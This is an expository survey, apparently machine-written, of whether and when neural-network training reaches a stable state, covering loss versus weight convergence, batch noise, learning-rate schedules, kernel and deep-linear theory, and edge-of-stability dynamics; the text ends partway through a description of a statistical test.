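# Predicting when neural network training and self-modifying systems reach a stable state

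## What counts as a stable state, and what would it mean to predict one?

Training a neural network repeatedly adjusts its weights, a large set of numbers, in small steps so that its outputs fit a body of data better. For a large language model, which produces text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another, a run can take millions of steps. Every step takes computing time, so the people paying for a run want to know in advance whether it will reach a stable state, when, and how good the network will be at that point. The same questions arise for systems that change themselves by retraining on text they produced or by rewriting their own code or instructions.

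The loss measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of data, and the purpose of training is to reduce it. The gradient of the loss lists its slope with respect to each weight. Gradient descent moves the weights a small distance against the gradient, over and over:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜgₜ

Here θₜ stands for the weights after t steps, gₜ for the gradient at those weights, and ηₜ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the update. The way the learning rate changes during a run is called its schedule. Computing the gradient over all the data at every step would take too much computation, so engineers use a random sample, called a batch. This method is called stochastic gradient descent, and the random error in the batch gradient, relative to the full one, is called batch noise. Language-model teams mostly use refinements such as AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight, but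 these are still rules that turn the current state into the next one.

A language model usually passes through several such iterations. In pretraining, it predicts the next token across a huge body of text. Fine-tuning is a shorter run on chosen examples, often demonstrations of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model acts, a program or a second model scores the outcome, and the update makes actions that scored well more likely. Each stage starts from the weights the previous one produced. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes how the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained the largest of its six open models on 15.1 trillion tokens of pretraining data and about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully curated data. The team then ran reinforcement learning separately in five domains, merged the results, and did a last round of fine-tuning. These later stages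 deliberately moved the model out of whatever state it had reached by the end of pretraining. Stability is therefore always relative to a particular process, with its own data and update rule.

### Five senses of "stable"

To settle is to enter a stated band, of loss, weights or behaviour, and never leave it again under the same process. The definition is empty until somebody names the quantity and the width of the band, and people who call a run stable may have any of five things in mind:

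- The weights stop moving, because the updates shrink to nothing.
- The loss stays in a band, whatever the weights do.
- The weights reach a stationary distribution: they keep moving, but the statistics of their movement no longer change.
- The behaviour stops changing, so that the network gives the same answers to the same inputs, or at least keeps the same score on a test.
- A self-modifying system stops altering itself, so that each new version of its code, prompt, weights or training data equals the last.

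A network's performance can level off while its weights keep moving. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, trained an image classifier for 300 passes through its data at a constant learning rate. The loss showed no clear progress after about 50 passes, yet the gradient never shrank towards zero, so the weights had not come to rest. On a smaller image set the gradient did go to zero, so the effect is common in large tasks but not universal. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021), in *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, resumed training five image networks whose performance had already converged. The steps stayed nearly constant in size, and the squared distance from the starting point kept growing as a power of the number of steps. That distance would have levelled off if the weights had reached a stationary distribution, so they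 had not reached one over that stretch either.

A model's behaviour can stop changing while its weights keep growing without limit. Suppose a classifier has one weight w, one training example, and the loss log(1 + e^(−w)). It answers correctly as soon as w is positive, and its answer never changes afterwards. But the gradient is never zero, so w grows for ever, roughly as the logarithm of ηt. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, w is about 11.5 after a million steps and 18.4 after a billion. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves the general result for linear classifiers on data that a flat boundary can separate. The direction of the weights converges to the boundary that keeps the greatest distance from the nearest examples, though much more slowly than the loss converges. The length of the weight vector grows without limit, which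 *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses in its account of the theorem.

The reverse case, in which the loss is level but behaviour is still changing, is more troubling for anyone watching a loss curve. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 31. Over a window of 7,500 updates, fixed in advance, the training loss varied by less than 8% in each of 20 runs and every training example stayed correct, while accuracy on unseen sums climbed from zero to above 90%. Their update rule takes steps of fixed length however small the gradient, which favours hidden change of this kind, so the result shows that such change can happen but is little evidence of how often it does.

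A claim that a model's behaviour has settled also needs to list the tests it is based on, because different measures can change in different ways during training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tracks Pythia 160M, a small open language model, from step 1,000 to step 10,000. The model's loss on a fixed sample of text fell at every checkpoint, from 3.734 to 2.677, while its accuracy on one forced-choice task dropped below chance and then recovered. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) reports that scores on such tasks keep reversing even late in pretraining.

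A self-modifying system can also be stable in one respect and not in another. If a language model edits its own instruction file after each task while its weights stay frozen, its behaviour may change with every edit. If a program rewrites its code every round but only renames its variables, its behaviour never changes.

### Gradient descent on a parabola

One weight θ and the loss L(θ) = λθ²/2 are enough to make most of this exact. The number λ > 0 is the curvature of the parabola, the minimum lies at θ = 0, and the gradient is λθ. Each step therefore multiplies the error by the same factor:

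θₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)θₜ, and so θₜ = (1 − ηλ)ᵗθ₀

The error shrinks to zero exactly when that factor lies between −1 and 1, that is, when 0 < η < 2/λ. When η is below 1/λ, the weight approaches the minimum from one side. Between 1/λ and 2/λ, it overshoots at every step but lands closer to the minimum each time. At exactly 2/λ, it alternates between θ₀ and −θ₀ forever with a constant loss, and above 2/λ it diverges.

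The same factor determines how long convergence takes. Shrinking the error a thousandfold takes ln(1000)/(−ln|1 − ηλ|) steps, which at η = 0.1 is 66 steps for λ = 1 and about 6,900 for λ = 0.01. Near a minimum, a network with many weights behaves roughly like a sum of such parabolas, some steep and some shallow, all sharing one learning rate. The steepest direction limits the learning rate, and the shallowest then determines how long convergence takes. If the curvatures are 1 and 0.01, η must stay below 2, and even at η = 1.9 the shallow direction needs about 360 steps. In a real network, the largest curvature, called the sharpness, changes as the weights move. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) discusses how gradient descent can then keep lowering the loss, unevenly, even when the learning rate exceeds the 2/λ limit.

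Now add batch noise: a random error ξₜ in each gradient, independent from step to step, with mean zero and variance σ². The update becomes θₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)θₜ − ηξₜ. Each step contracts the old error and injects a new one, so the weight never rests, not even if it lands exactly on the minimum. Its variance V does become steady, and a steady variance has to reproduce itself from one step to the next:

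V = (1 − ηλ)²V + η²σ², which gives V = ησ²/(λ(2 − ηλ))

*Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) works through the same example, and *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) derives an equivalent formula. A common approximation treats training as continuous in time and gives a variance of ησ²/(2λ) instead. *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) points out the term this leaves out. The missing term hardly matters when ηλ is small, but at ηλ = 1.9 the true variance is twenty times the approximate one.

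The average loss in this steady state is λV/2 = ησ²/(2(2 − ηλ)). With η = 0.1 and σ = 1, the weight typically strays 0.23 from the minimum when λ = 1 and 2.2 when λ = 0.01, yet the average losses are 0.026 and 0.025. The loss therefore gives almost no indication of how far the weights stray in shallow directions.

Strictly speaking, even the loss does not settle here. If the noise is Gaussian, it will eventually push the weight outside any band, however wide, and only an average over more and more steps converges. Practical claims about noisy training therefore have to be about averages or a stated number of further steps.

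In this example, "convergence" covers three separate questions. Whether the process settles depends on the learning rate and the largest curvature. When it settles depends on the smallest curvature and the tolerance. The value at which it settles depends on the noise. Somebody who knows λ and η but not σ² can predict whether the process will reach a steady pattern and how fast, but not the loss at which it will settle.

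### Forecast, extrapolation, recognition

A person can also make such a claim at three different times. A forecast comes before the first step and uses knowledge of the network, the data and the update rule. An extrapolation uses a prefix, the part of the run's curve already observed. Recognition comes last, after the run has gone on for a while, and means determining whether it has already settled.

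In a noiseless example with two weights, the curvatures are 1 and 0.01, both weights start at 1, and η = 0.1. A forecaster who knows the curvatures can calculate the whole run. An observer with only the loss curve sees the loss fall from 0.505 to about 0.012 in the first 20 steps. Extrapolating exponentially from those two points gives a loss below one millionth by step 71. The true loss at step 71 is 0.0043, and it takes more than 4,200 steps to fall below one millionth. The extrapolation fails because the early drop came almost entirely from the steep direction, where the loss falls quickly.

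Recognizing a stable state is not much easier than predicting one. At step 71 the loss is under 1% of its starting value and falls by only 0.2% per step. The loss has settled below 0.01, but the weights are far from settled, since the second weight has covered only 7% of the distance to its final value. A finite record also cannot establish the "never leave it again" part of the definition. That requires an argument about the process itself, and computability theory limits what any single method of argument can decide about processes in general.

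Teams that train models do all three. The K2 Team chose its main pretraining settings in advance through small experiments, and took its learning rates from a rule fitted across model sizes. Scaling laws, formulas that relate loss to model size and data, similarly predict the final loss in advance. *MiniLingua* (2025), which presents a small model for European languages, relied on recognizing a plateau. It held the learning rate at 0.0025 for 40,000 steps, then cut it to 0.0005 after seeing that improvement was slowing. That plateau was specific to the learning rate. On the parabola the noise floor is nearly proportional to the learning rate η, so a run that has stopped improving at one rate can start improving again at a lower one.

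### Stillness that the schedule imposes

Large language-model runs usually end because the token budget is used up. Teams lower the learning rate shortly before the end. A popular schedule, warmup–stable–decay, quickly raises the rate to its peak, holds it there for most of the run, and then reduces it. The decay commonly takes up 20% of training and goes to zero, according to *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025). In the run described in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the rate decayed to 5% of its peak over the last 30% of steps. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a loss that decreases steadily to roughly 1.7 by the end of a 7.1-trillion-token run, and mentions no plateau.

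*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of learning-rate decay most clearly. The team planned for about 10 trillion tokens. During the first phase of pretraining their 8-billion-parameter model, they forked the run at intervals and lowered the learning rate to zero on each fork, while the main run continued at the full rate. The forks ended at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens, and test scores on each rose rapidly once the decay began. The run therefore produced three models that looked finished, each at a different level of performance, although training would not have settled at any of those levels by itself.

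The parabola accounts for both effects, since a smaller η lowers the noise floor and also shortens the steps. Hu and colleagues show that with the schedule ηₜ = η/(2 + tηλ), the average error and the variance both shrink in proportion to 1/t. But if the rate falls too quickly, the weight can stop far from the minimum. For example, if the rate starts at 0.1 and drops by 1% per step, with λ = 0.01 and no noise, the weight stops moving, just as it would at the minimum, but with 90% of its original error left. Real schedules that end at zero after a fixed number of steps carry the same risk in shallow directions of the loss.

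Averaging a model's weights over time is another way to get steady weights while training continues to change them. The K2 Team held the learning rate constant to the end of pretraining in all but its smallest model, and then averaged the last checkpoints. On the parabola with η = 0.1, a running average that keeps 99% of its old value at each step cuts the variance to about 9% of its unaveraged level for λ = 1, but only to 91% for λ = 0.01. Steadier weights are not always better. In experiments on an image-generating model, Hu and colleagues found that combining decay with averaging gave the steadiest weights but also weakened late progress. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that a model can be a better starting point for fine-tuning if its learning rate was never lowered.

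Different users need different predictions. Someone budgeting compute wants the loss at a given number of tokens, which is useful even if the run hasn't settled. Someone deciding which of several runs to stop has to extrapolate from the part of each run completed so far, and will go wrong by comparing a run whose learning rate is decaying with one still at its peak rate. Liu and colleagues chose their schedule partly to make checkpoints comparable. Someone scheduling safety tests cares about behaviour, and a test result applies to the version tested. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, so a result from the end of pretraining can go out of date quickly. A checkpoint from just before the decay may also be a poor substitute for the finished model. The LLM-jp models' scores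 rose sharply when the decay began after about 10 trillion tokens, most of all on reasoning and arithmetic problems.

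## For which simplified networks can the training time be calculated in advance?

Theorists can calculate the training time on a parabola from its curvature, but this doesn't work for a real network, whose loss has many curvatures that change during training. They therefore either make assumptions about the loss or replace the network with one they can solve. Their predictions get weaker as the models get closer to the networks engineers train. For the simplest models they can calculate the number of steps, but for ordinary networks they can mostly prove only that training eventually converges.

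### A loss that is never flat above its minimum

On a parabola, the slope gets steeper as the loss rises above its minimum. In 1963 Boris Polyak showed that a property of this kind is enough to guarantee fast convergence, and Stanisław Łojasiewicz published a more general inequality in the same year. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, applied the old condition to a range of machine-learning problems. It requires a number μ > 0 such that, for all weights θ,

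½‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ μ(L(θ) − L*)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss and L* is the lowest possible loss. The convergence time follows in three lines. Suppose the curvature never exceeds Λ. A step of −η∇L then changes the loss by at most −η‖∇L‖² + Λη²‖∇L‖²/2. If η is no larger than 1/Λ, this is at most −η‖∇L‖²/2, and by the condition at most −ημ(L − L*). Each step therefore multiplies the excess loss by 1 − ημ or less, and after t steps

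L(θₜ) − L* ≤ (1 − ημ)ᵗ (L(θ₀) − L*)

With ημ = 10⁻⁴, a thousandfold reduction takes at most ln(1000)/10⁻⁴ steps, or about 69,000.

This is an upper bound, and the true time can be far shorter. On a parabola with curvature λ, the condition holds with μ = λ, but each step multiplies the loss by (1 − ηλ)², so the true time is about half the bound. Karimi and colleagues also give the example x² + 3 sin²x, which is not convex but satisfies the condition with μ = 1/32. Its curvature never exceeds 8, so at η = 1/8 the bound is about 1,765 steps for a thousandfold reduction in loss. Starting from x = 3, gradient descent needs eight steps. Even with the largest valid μ for this function, about 0.175, the bound is about 310 steps. The bound applies the slowest possible rate to every step, but the actual run passes through the slow region quickly.

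As on the parabola, batch noise keeps the average excess loss above zero when the learning rate is fixed, but a suitably decreasing rate brings it down at least as fast as a constant divided by t.

This condition fails for most networks. If it holds everywhere, every point where the gradient vanishes must be a global minimum, but Karimi and colleagues note that typical deep networks have other such points. The condition also fails for the one-weight classifier whose weight grows forever. There the slope shrinks in proportion to the loss, so its square eventually drops below any fixed multiple of the loss, and the loss falls only like 1/t. Requiring the condition only in the region that the run passes through restores the bound, provided that region is known.

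### Very wide networks

A layered network passes its input through successive layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum z of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(z, 0). The number of neurons in a layer is its width. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that training becomes simple as the hidden layers grow infinitely wide, because each weight then needs to move so little that the network's output changes in proportion to the change in its weights. This approximation is called the linearised model.

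Let rᵢ be the network's error on training example xᵢ. With a squared-error loss, one step changes the weights by −η Σᵢ rᵢ∇f(xᵢ), where ∇f(xᵢ) lists how strongly the output for xᵢ responds to each weight. The output for another example xⱼ then changes by about −η Σᵢ K(xⱼ, xᵢ)rᵢ, with

K(xⱼ, xᵢ) = ∇f(xⱼ) · ∇f(xᵢ)

This K is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much correcting the error on one example changes the output for another. At infinite width it stays constant throughout training, and the vector of all errors obeys rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηK)rₜ, which is the parabola's equation with a matrix in place of the curvature. Each eigenvector of K is a pattern of error across the training examples that K only rescales, by its eigenvalue λᵢ. Each pattern therefore shrinks independently, by a factor of 1 − ηλᵢ per step, or as e^(−λᵢt) in continuous time.

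Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, made this precise for ReLU networks of finite width with one hidden layer. If the initial weights are small and the layer is wide enough, the total error after t steps is

‖rₜ‖ ≈ √( Σᵢ (1 − ηλᵢ)²ᵗ (vᵢ · y)² )

where y lists the target labels and vᵢ is the i-th eigenvector. For inputs of length one, the kernel entry for two examples is x·x′(π − arccos(x·x′))/2π. Take two examples with x·x′ = 0.9. The eigenvalues are 0.885 for equal errors and 0.115 for opposite ones. At η = 0.1, a thousandfold reduction in error takes about 75 steps if the two examples have the same label and about 600 if they have opposite labels. The inputs are identical in both cases, and the formula gives the difference without any training.

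The formula also explains why networks take longer to fit random labels than true ones. On two classes each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR (small photographs), Arora and colleagues found that the true labels lay mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. Random labels were spread almost evenly over all the eigenvectors, and training on them was slower. The same kernel can be used before training to estimate the error on unseen data. For n examples, the main term of the researchers' bound on that error is √(2yᵀK⁻¹y/n). As they mixed in more random labels, this term followed the trend of the measured error.

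The formula's guarantee requires a width that grows as n⁷, where n is the number of training examples. For 1,000 examples, n⁷ is 10²¹ neurons, and other factors in the requirement increase the width further. An older and cruder guarantee of zero training loss requires n⁶. *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (2021) describes such finite-width results as "fairly pessimistic" about both speed and width. A network too narrow for the theorem may still follow the formula closely, and Jacot and colleagues found in experiments that wide networks behaved much like the infinite limit. Great depth can also be a problem, because the smallest eigenvalue determines how fast the slowest pattern disappears. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) points out that training in this regime fails if that eigenvalue reaches zero as layers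 are added.

The more serious omission is feature learning, in which hidden neurons come to respond to properties of the data that are useful for the task. In the theorem for one hidden layer, the distance any neuron's weights move shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the width. Jacot and colleagues observe that in deeper networks, too, each hidden neuron changes less as width grows, although the neurons' combined change still matters. The limiting kernel is fixed before training and does not depend on the labels, so calculations based on it leave out much of the reason for using deep networks. The approximation is more plausible for fine-tuning, which starts from weights that already work fairly well. Sums of such exponentials also appear in models of pretraining loss curves.

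### Deep linear networks

Deep linear networks have no nonlinearity, but their features still change during training. With two layers of weights, the output is W₂W₁x. A single matrix could represent the same function, but the extra layer changes how the network learns. The gradient for each layer contains the other layer's weights, which makes the training equations nonlinear. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved these equations for a special class of starting weights.

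They assumed that the input components are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and that the learning rate is small enough to treat time as continuous. The correlations between inputs and targets then break down into modes. Each mode links one pattern in the input to one pattern in the output, with a strength s. If the starting weights are suitably aligned, the modes do not interact, and each reduces to two numbers: a in the first layer and b in the second. Their product has to reach s. Gradient descent on (s − ab)²/2 gives

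τ·da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ·db/dt = a(s − ab)

where τ is one over the learning rate and t counts passes through the data. For small starting weights it is reasonable to set a equal to b. The product u = ab then follows

τ·du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Separating the variables and integrating from u₀ to u₁ gives the learning time:

t = (τ/2s) · ln[ u₁(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u₁)) ]

Learning a mode from u₀ = 0.001 to 99% of s takes about 5.75τ for s = 1 and 46τ for s = 0.1. A linear network with a single layer of weights would need about 4.6τ for either mode, because its u obeys τ·du/dt = s − u. So the extra layer makes weak correlations slow to learn.

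The factor u on the right-hand side produces the plateaus. While the weights in both layers are small, each layer's gradient is also small, and u grows exponentially from a tiny value. With s = 1, u takes 2.4τ to climb from 0.001 to 10% of its final value, then 2.2τ to go from 10% to 90%. If u starts at one millionth instead, reaching 10% takes 5.8τ, but going from 10% to 90% still takes 2.2τ.

Suppose the data contain both modes, with strengths 1 and 0.1. The loss starts at about 0.504 and falls to 0.0047 by 5.75τ, when the network has learned 99% of the strong mode and 3% of the weak one. Over roughly the next 6τ, the loss falls only to 0.0041. The network then learns the weak mode faster, and by 34τ the loss is about 80 times lower still. With many modes of different strengths, the loss curve looks like a staircase. Anyone who knows the strengths can calculate when the next drop will come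 while the curve still looks flat.

This model also violates the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, because the gradient is zero at a = b = 0 even though the loss there is far from its minimum. That point is a saddle, where the loss falls in some directions and rises or stays level in others. Saxe and colleagues note that linear networks have saddles but no local minima other than global ones, so training can be slow for a long time without getting stuck permanently.

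Starting weights also determine how learning time depends on depth. The theory predicts that, with the best learning rate for each depth, adding layers to a suitably aligned network increases its learning time by only a finite amount, however many are added. The researchers trained linear networks with 3 to 100 layers on MNIST, and learning time leveled off as predicted. With ordinary random weights, scaled to preserve the size of signals across layers, learning time kept growing with depth.

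The same curves described a nonlinear network reasonably well on one artificial data set, but Saxe and colleagues expect this to depend on the problem. They also do not expect the solutions to stay accurate once a network's nonlinearities take effect. *Neural networks* (2023), a review of the field, describes a "gold standard" that nobody has reached: an exact solution for training error and error on unseen data, at any depth and for data of any structure. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) moves closer to this by calculating the training dynamics of modules made from linear networks, and uses them to build a theory of feature learning in ReLU networks. The approach makes sense because a ReLU neuron is linear while it stays on, or stays off, for a given input. But training can switch neurons on and off, so an exact calculation has to account for when this happens.

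### Convergence proofs for ordinary ReLU networks

The mathematician Arnulf Jentzen and several co-authors have studied ReLU networks without assuming infinite width or linear layers. They started with a very simple task. In *A proof of convergence for gradient descent*, Cheridito, Jentzen and colleagues (2021) considered a network with one input and one hidden layer that must output the same number α for every input between 0 and 1. They proved that the loss tends to zero if the learning rate is at most (4‖θ₀‖ + 6|α| + 2)⁻², where ‖θ₀‖ is the length of the initial weight vector. With ‖θ₀‖ = 10 and α = 1, the limit on the learning rate is about 0.0004. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never increases during training, to show that the weights stay bounded. The theorem doesn't give the number of training steps, even though the network could solve this task by adjusting the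 constant it adds to its output and switching off everything else.

Gradient descent on an arbitrary smooth function can oscillate for ever without approaching any single point, so for less trivial targets this possibility must be ruled out first. In *Existence, uniqueness, and convergence rates for gradient flows*, Eberle, Jentzen and colleagues (2021) ruled out such oscillation for networks with one hidden layer, assuming that the target and the input distribution are piecewise polynomial. The loss then satisfies a weaker, local relative of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, so continuous-time training either sends the weights to infinity or converges to a critical point, where the (suitably generalised) gradient is zero. If it converges, there are constants C and β such that at time t the weights are within C(1 + t)^(−β) of their limit and the loss is within C/(1 + t) of its limit.

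The theorem establishes that C and β exist but doesn't give their values, so it can't be used to calculate the training time in advance. The loss is guaranteed to be within 0.001 of its limit by t = 999 if C is 1, but only by about t = 1,000,000,000 if C is a million. Training may also converge to a critical point with a high loss.

Jentzen and Riekert (2022), in *On the existence of global minima and convergence analyses*, extended the continuous-time result to any number of layers. For ordinary gradient descent, they proved that the loss tends to zero in a combined limit of more steps, more random restarts, wider networks and smaller learning rates. This result assumes that the loss has a sufficiently regular global minimum, which some problems lack. If the target jumps from one value to another, a network can approximate it arbitrarily closely but never exactly, and improving the fit indefinitely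 drives the weights to infinity. Jentzen and Riekert still called convergence an open problem "in all practically relevant scenarios".

Later results suggest that training usually stops short of the best possible loss. Do, Hannibal and Jentzen proved in *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (2024) that stochastic gradient descent, Adam and several related methods fail to reach the global minimum with a probability that approaches one as ReLU networks grow. This happens because some ReLU neurons start out with an output of zero for every possible input. These inactive neurons receive no gradient and never change, so the network never uses capacity that could have lowered its loss.

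This does not contradict the theory of very wide networks, in which the training loss goes to zero, because the two sets of results make different assumptions. The kernel proofs fix the number of examples and make the network vastly wider. Do and colleagues assume that even the best weights leave some training loss. If no input appears twice, this requires the data set to outgrow the network. They also stress that training can miss the minimum without failing, since the loss may settle only slightly above the best value. *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (Do, Jentzen and Riekert, 2025) followed up with a result about the optimal loss itself.

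Some evidence suggests that the remaining gap is small. In *Convergence to good non-optimal critical points in the training of neural networks*, Ibragimov, Jentzen and Riekert (2022) studied a network with one input and one hidden layer in which training changes only the biases, the constants added to the neurons' weighted sums. With high probability, continuous-time training avoids all the bad local minima and ends at a point whose loss approaches zero as the network gets wider. Their simulations of ordinary training, with up to five layers and with both stochastic gradient descent and Adam, were consistent with this result. However, using closeness to the best possible loss for forecasting requires knowing what that loss is.

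### How long the worst case can take

The argument behind the Polyak–Łojasiewicz bound gives a weaker guarantee even without the condition. With η = 1/Λ, each step lowers the loss by at least ‖∇L‖²/2Λ, and the total reduction cannot exceed L(θ₀) − L*. So at some point in the first T steps, the squared gradient norm must be at most 2Λ(L(θ₀) − L*)/T. If Λ and the initial excess loss are both 1, 20,000 steps are enough to reach a gradient norm of 0.01 and 2 million are enough for 0.001, so each tenfold reduction takes a hundred times as many steps. A small gradient doesn't always mean that training is over, because the run may be crossing a plateau near a saddle point.

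A better algorithm is unlikely to avoid such long running times in every case. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (Fearnley, Goldberg, Hollender and Savani, 2021) proves that finding approximate stationary points of smooth functions in a bounded region is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD ∩ PLS, even with only two variables. Nobody knows an efficient general algorithm for this class, meaning one whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of digits of precision. The result concerns functions constructed to be difficult, so it limits what can be guaranteed for all functions but is weak evidence about a typical training run.

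### What is missing before a real run

To use the Polyak–Łojasiewicz bound, a forecaster needs μ, which depends on the flattest place the run will visit. Usually nobody knows the run's path in advance, and the lowest possible loss L* is generally unknown as well.

The kernel is easier to obtain, because a team can compute it from the data and the initial weights. But it has an entry for every pair of examples, so a million examples give a trillion entries. The team would also have to know in advance that the kernel will hardly change during training, and it does change in a network that learns features.

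For a deep linear network, every quantity in the formula can be measured before training starts. The mode strengths s come from the data, and u₀ comes from the initial weights. The training time depends only logarithmically on u₀, so making u₀ a thousand times smaller adds only about 3.5τ/s. An error in s matters much more, since halving s roughly doubles the time. For a nonlinear network trained on text, nobody knows which correlations would correspond to the modes, so s cannot be measured.

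Predicting the training time of a ReLU network requires C, β and some assurance that the weights will stay bounded. The general convergence theorems give no way to find any of these in advance.

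## Does a flat loss mean that the network has stopped changing?

A network can keep changing after its loss goes flat, because the loss is one number averaged over the training data, and very different weights can produce the same number. Most people still treat a run as finished once the loss curve goes flat, since theory rarely gives a stopping time for a real network.

A network's weights can keep changing while its loss stays flat. Suppose a network with two weights, a and b, outputs the product ab and the target is 1, so that the loss is (1 − ab)²/2. Every pair with ab = 1 has zero loss, so the weights can move along this curve from (1, 1) to (5, 0.2) without changing the loss. The sharpness, which is a² + b² on the curve, rises from 2 to about 25, but the network computes the same function throughout. In a larger network, two sets of weights with equal training loss can give different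 answers to inputs outside the training data, so a flat training loss doesn't show that the network's function has stopped changing.

### The weights: training at the edge of stability

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) measured how a network's sharpness changes during training. The sharpness rose until it reached the parabola's limit of 2/η, which is 200 at a learning rate of 0.01. The weights then began to oscillate, as they would on a parabola that is too steep, but training did not diverge. The sharpness hovered around 2/η, and the loss went up and down from step to step but fell over longer spans. When the researchers lowered the learning rate partway through, the sharpness immediately began to rise again until it reached the new, higher limit.

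The two-weight network shows why oscillation need not end in divergence. Write r for the error 1 − ab. One step adds ηbr to a and ηar to b, and multiplying out gives an exact rule for the imbalance between the two weights:

a² − b² → (1 − η²r²)(a² − b²)

As long as the error keeps oscillating, the imbalance shrinks and the weights move towards a flatter part of the valley. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20. One run starts at a = 5 and b = 0.19, close to a minimum with sharpness 25. The loss climbs from 0.001 to 8.9 in 12 steps, but by step 18 it is below its starting value again. The weights settle near (3.57, 0.28), where the sharpness is about 12.8.

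That is far below the limit of 20, whereas deep networks end just below their limit. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out this gap in simple models in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*. They construct a slightly richer function that closes the gap, and they prove why training on it from a large region of starting points ends with a sharpness close to 2/η.

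*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) gives a more general account by modelling the average path and leaving out the individual oscillations. Suppose the weights swing by a distance x to either side of a slowly moving centre, along the sharpest direction. Let S be the sharpness at the centre and q the average of x². If the gradient is expanded to second order, the term proportional to x averages out to zero, and the mean gradient is

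∇L + ½q∇S

So the oscillation pushes the centre towards lower sharpness, in addition to the usual push towards lower loss. Requiring S to stay at 2/η determines the size of the oscillation, q = −2(∇L · ∇S)/‖∇S‖². In experiments, these averaged equations accurately predicted the long-run path of training. But they can feasibly be computed only for small networks on small data sets. They also lose accuracy at large learning rates and may not work well with ReLU neurons. They are therefore more useful for explaining the phenomenon than for forecasting a large run.

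### Weights that never come to rest

Ordinary training also has batch noise. Zhang, Li and colleagues, whose image classifier had a flat loss and a gradient that stayed well above zero, ruled out several mundane explanations. The effect appeared under more than one learning-rate schedule. With the standard schedule, which cuts the rate tenfold every 30 passes through the data, the loss levelled off within each period while the length of the gradient hardly changed. The effect also appeared in Transformer-XL, a language model with smooth nonlinearities, so it does not depend on images or ReLU neurons. Lowering a constant learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 and 0.001 made the gradient longer, whereas the parabola would suggest a shorter one.

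*Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) found that the length of the gradient shrank during training for BERT, a language model, and for a classifier of small photographs. It hardly shrank for GPT-2, and it grew for a classifier trained on the much larger ImageNet collection. The last two networks kept improving anyway, so the length of the gradient is a poor guide to progress.

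A balance condition helps to explain this. In a steady state, one more step leaves the average loss unchanged. On the parabola with batch noise, that requirement gives

average of (full gradient)² = (ηλ/2) × average of (batch gradient)²

If the curvature λ is fixed, a smaller learning rate η means a smaller gradient. But if the curvature rises as the learning rate falls, as it does at the edge of stability, the product ηλ hardly changes and the gradient need not shrink. Zhang and colleagues derive a similar relation for networks and call the argument heuristic and somewhat speculative.

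In some networks, gradient descent may have almost no points where it can settle. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which divide a signal by its length plus a tiny constant ε that prevents division by zero. According to *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent*, stationary points in such networks exist only where the signal is about as short as ε, and the sharpness there is of the order of 1/ε. With ε = 10⁻⁵, gradient descent could settle at such a point only if its learning rate were below roughly 0.00002.

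Even if the weights keep moving, the share of time they spend at each point can settle. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the function 100 sin θ₁ sin θ₂, whose curvature never exceeds 100. Gradient descent converges to a point at η = 0.01, but at η = 0.04, above the limit of 0.02, it ends up jumping among a few points forever. The loss jumps too, but its running average converges because the share of time spent at each point becomes constant. Mathematicians call this distribution of time an invariant measure, the general form of a stationary distribution, because a further update leaves it unchanged.

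The researchers then proved that for a broad class of networks the average change in loss per step, over the first n steps, shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by √n. Most of the proof shows that the weights stay within a bounded region. The result then follows almost directly, because the changes in loss add up to the total drop, and a bounded loss can drop only so far. The theorem doesn't give the final level of the loss, or even guarantee that the running average of the loss converges. The mathematician Jean-Christophe Yoccoz constructed a continuous process in a bounded region whose running average never converges, but nobody knows whether gradient descent can behave that way.

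### A statistical test for a steady state

If the weights keep moving, recognising a stable state is a statistical problem. Georg Pflug proposed a test in the 1980s that uses only the batch gradients, which training computes anyway:

1. Run stochastic gradient descent at a constant learning rate, and ignore an initial stretch of steps.
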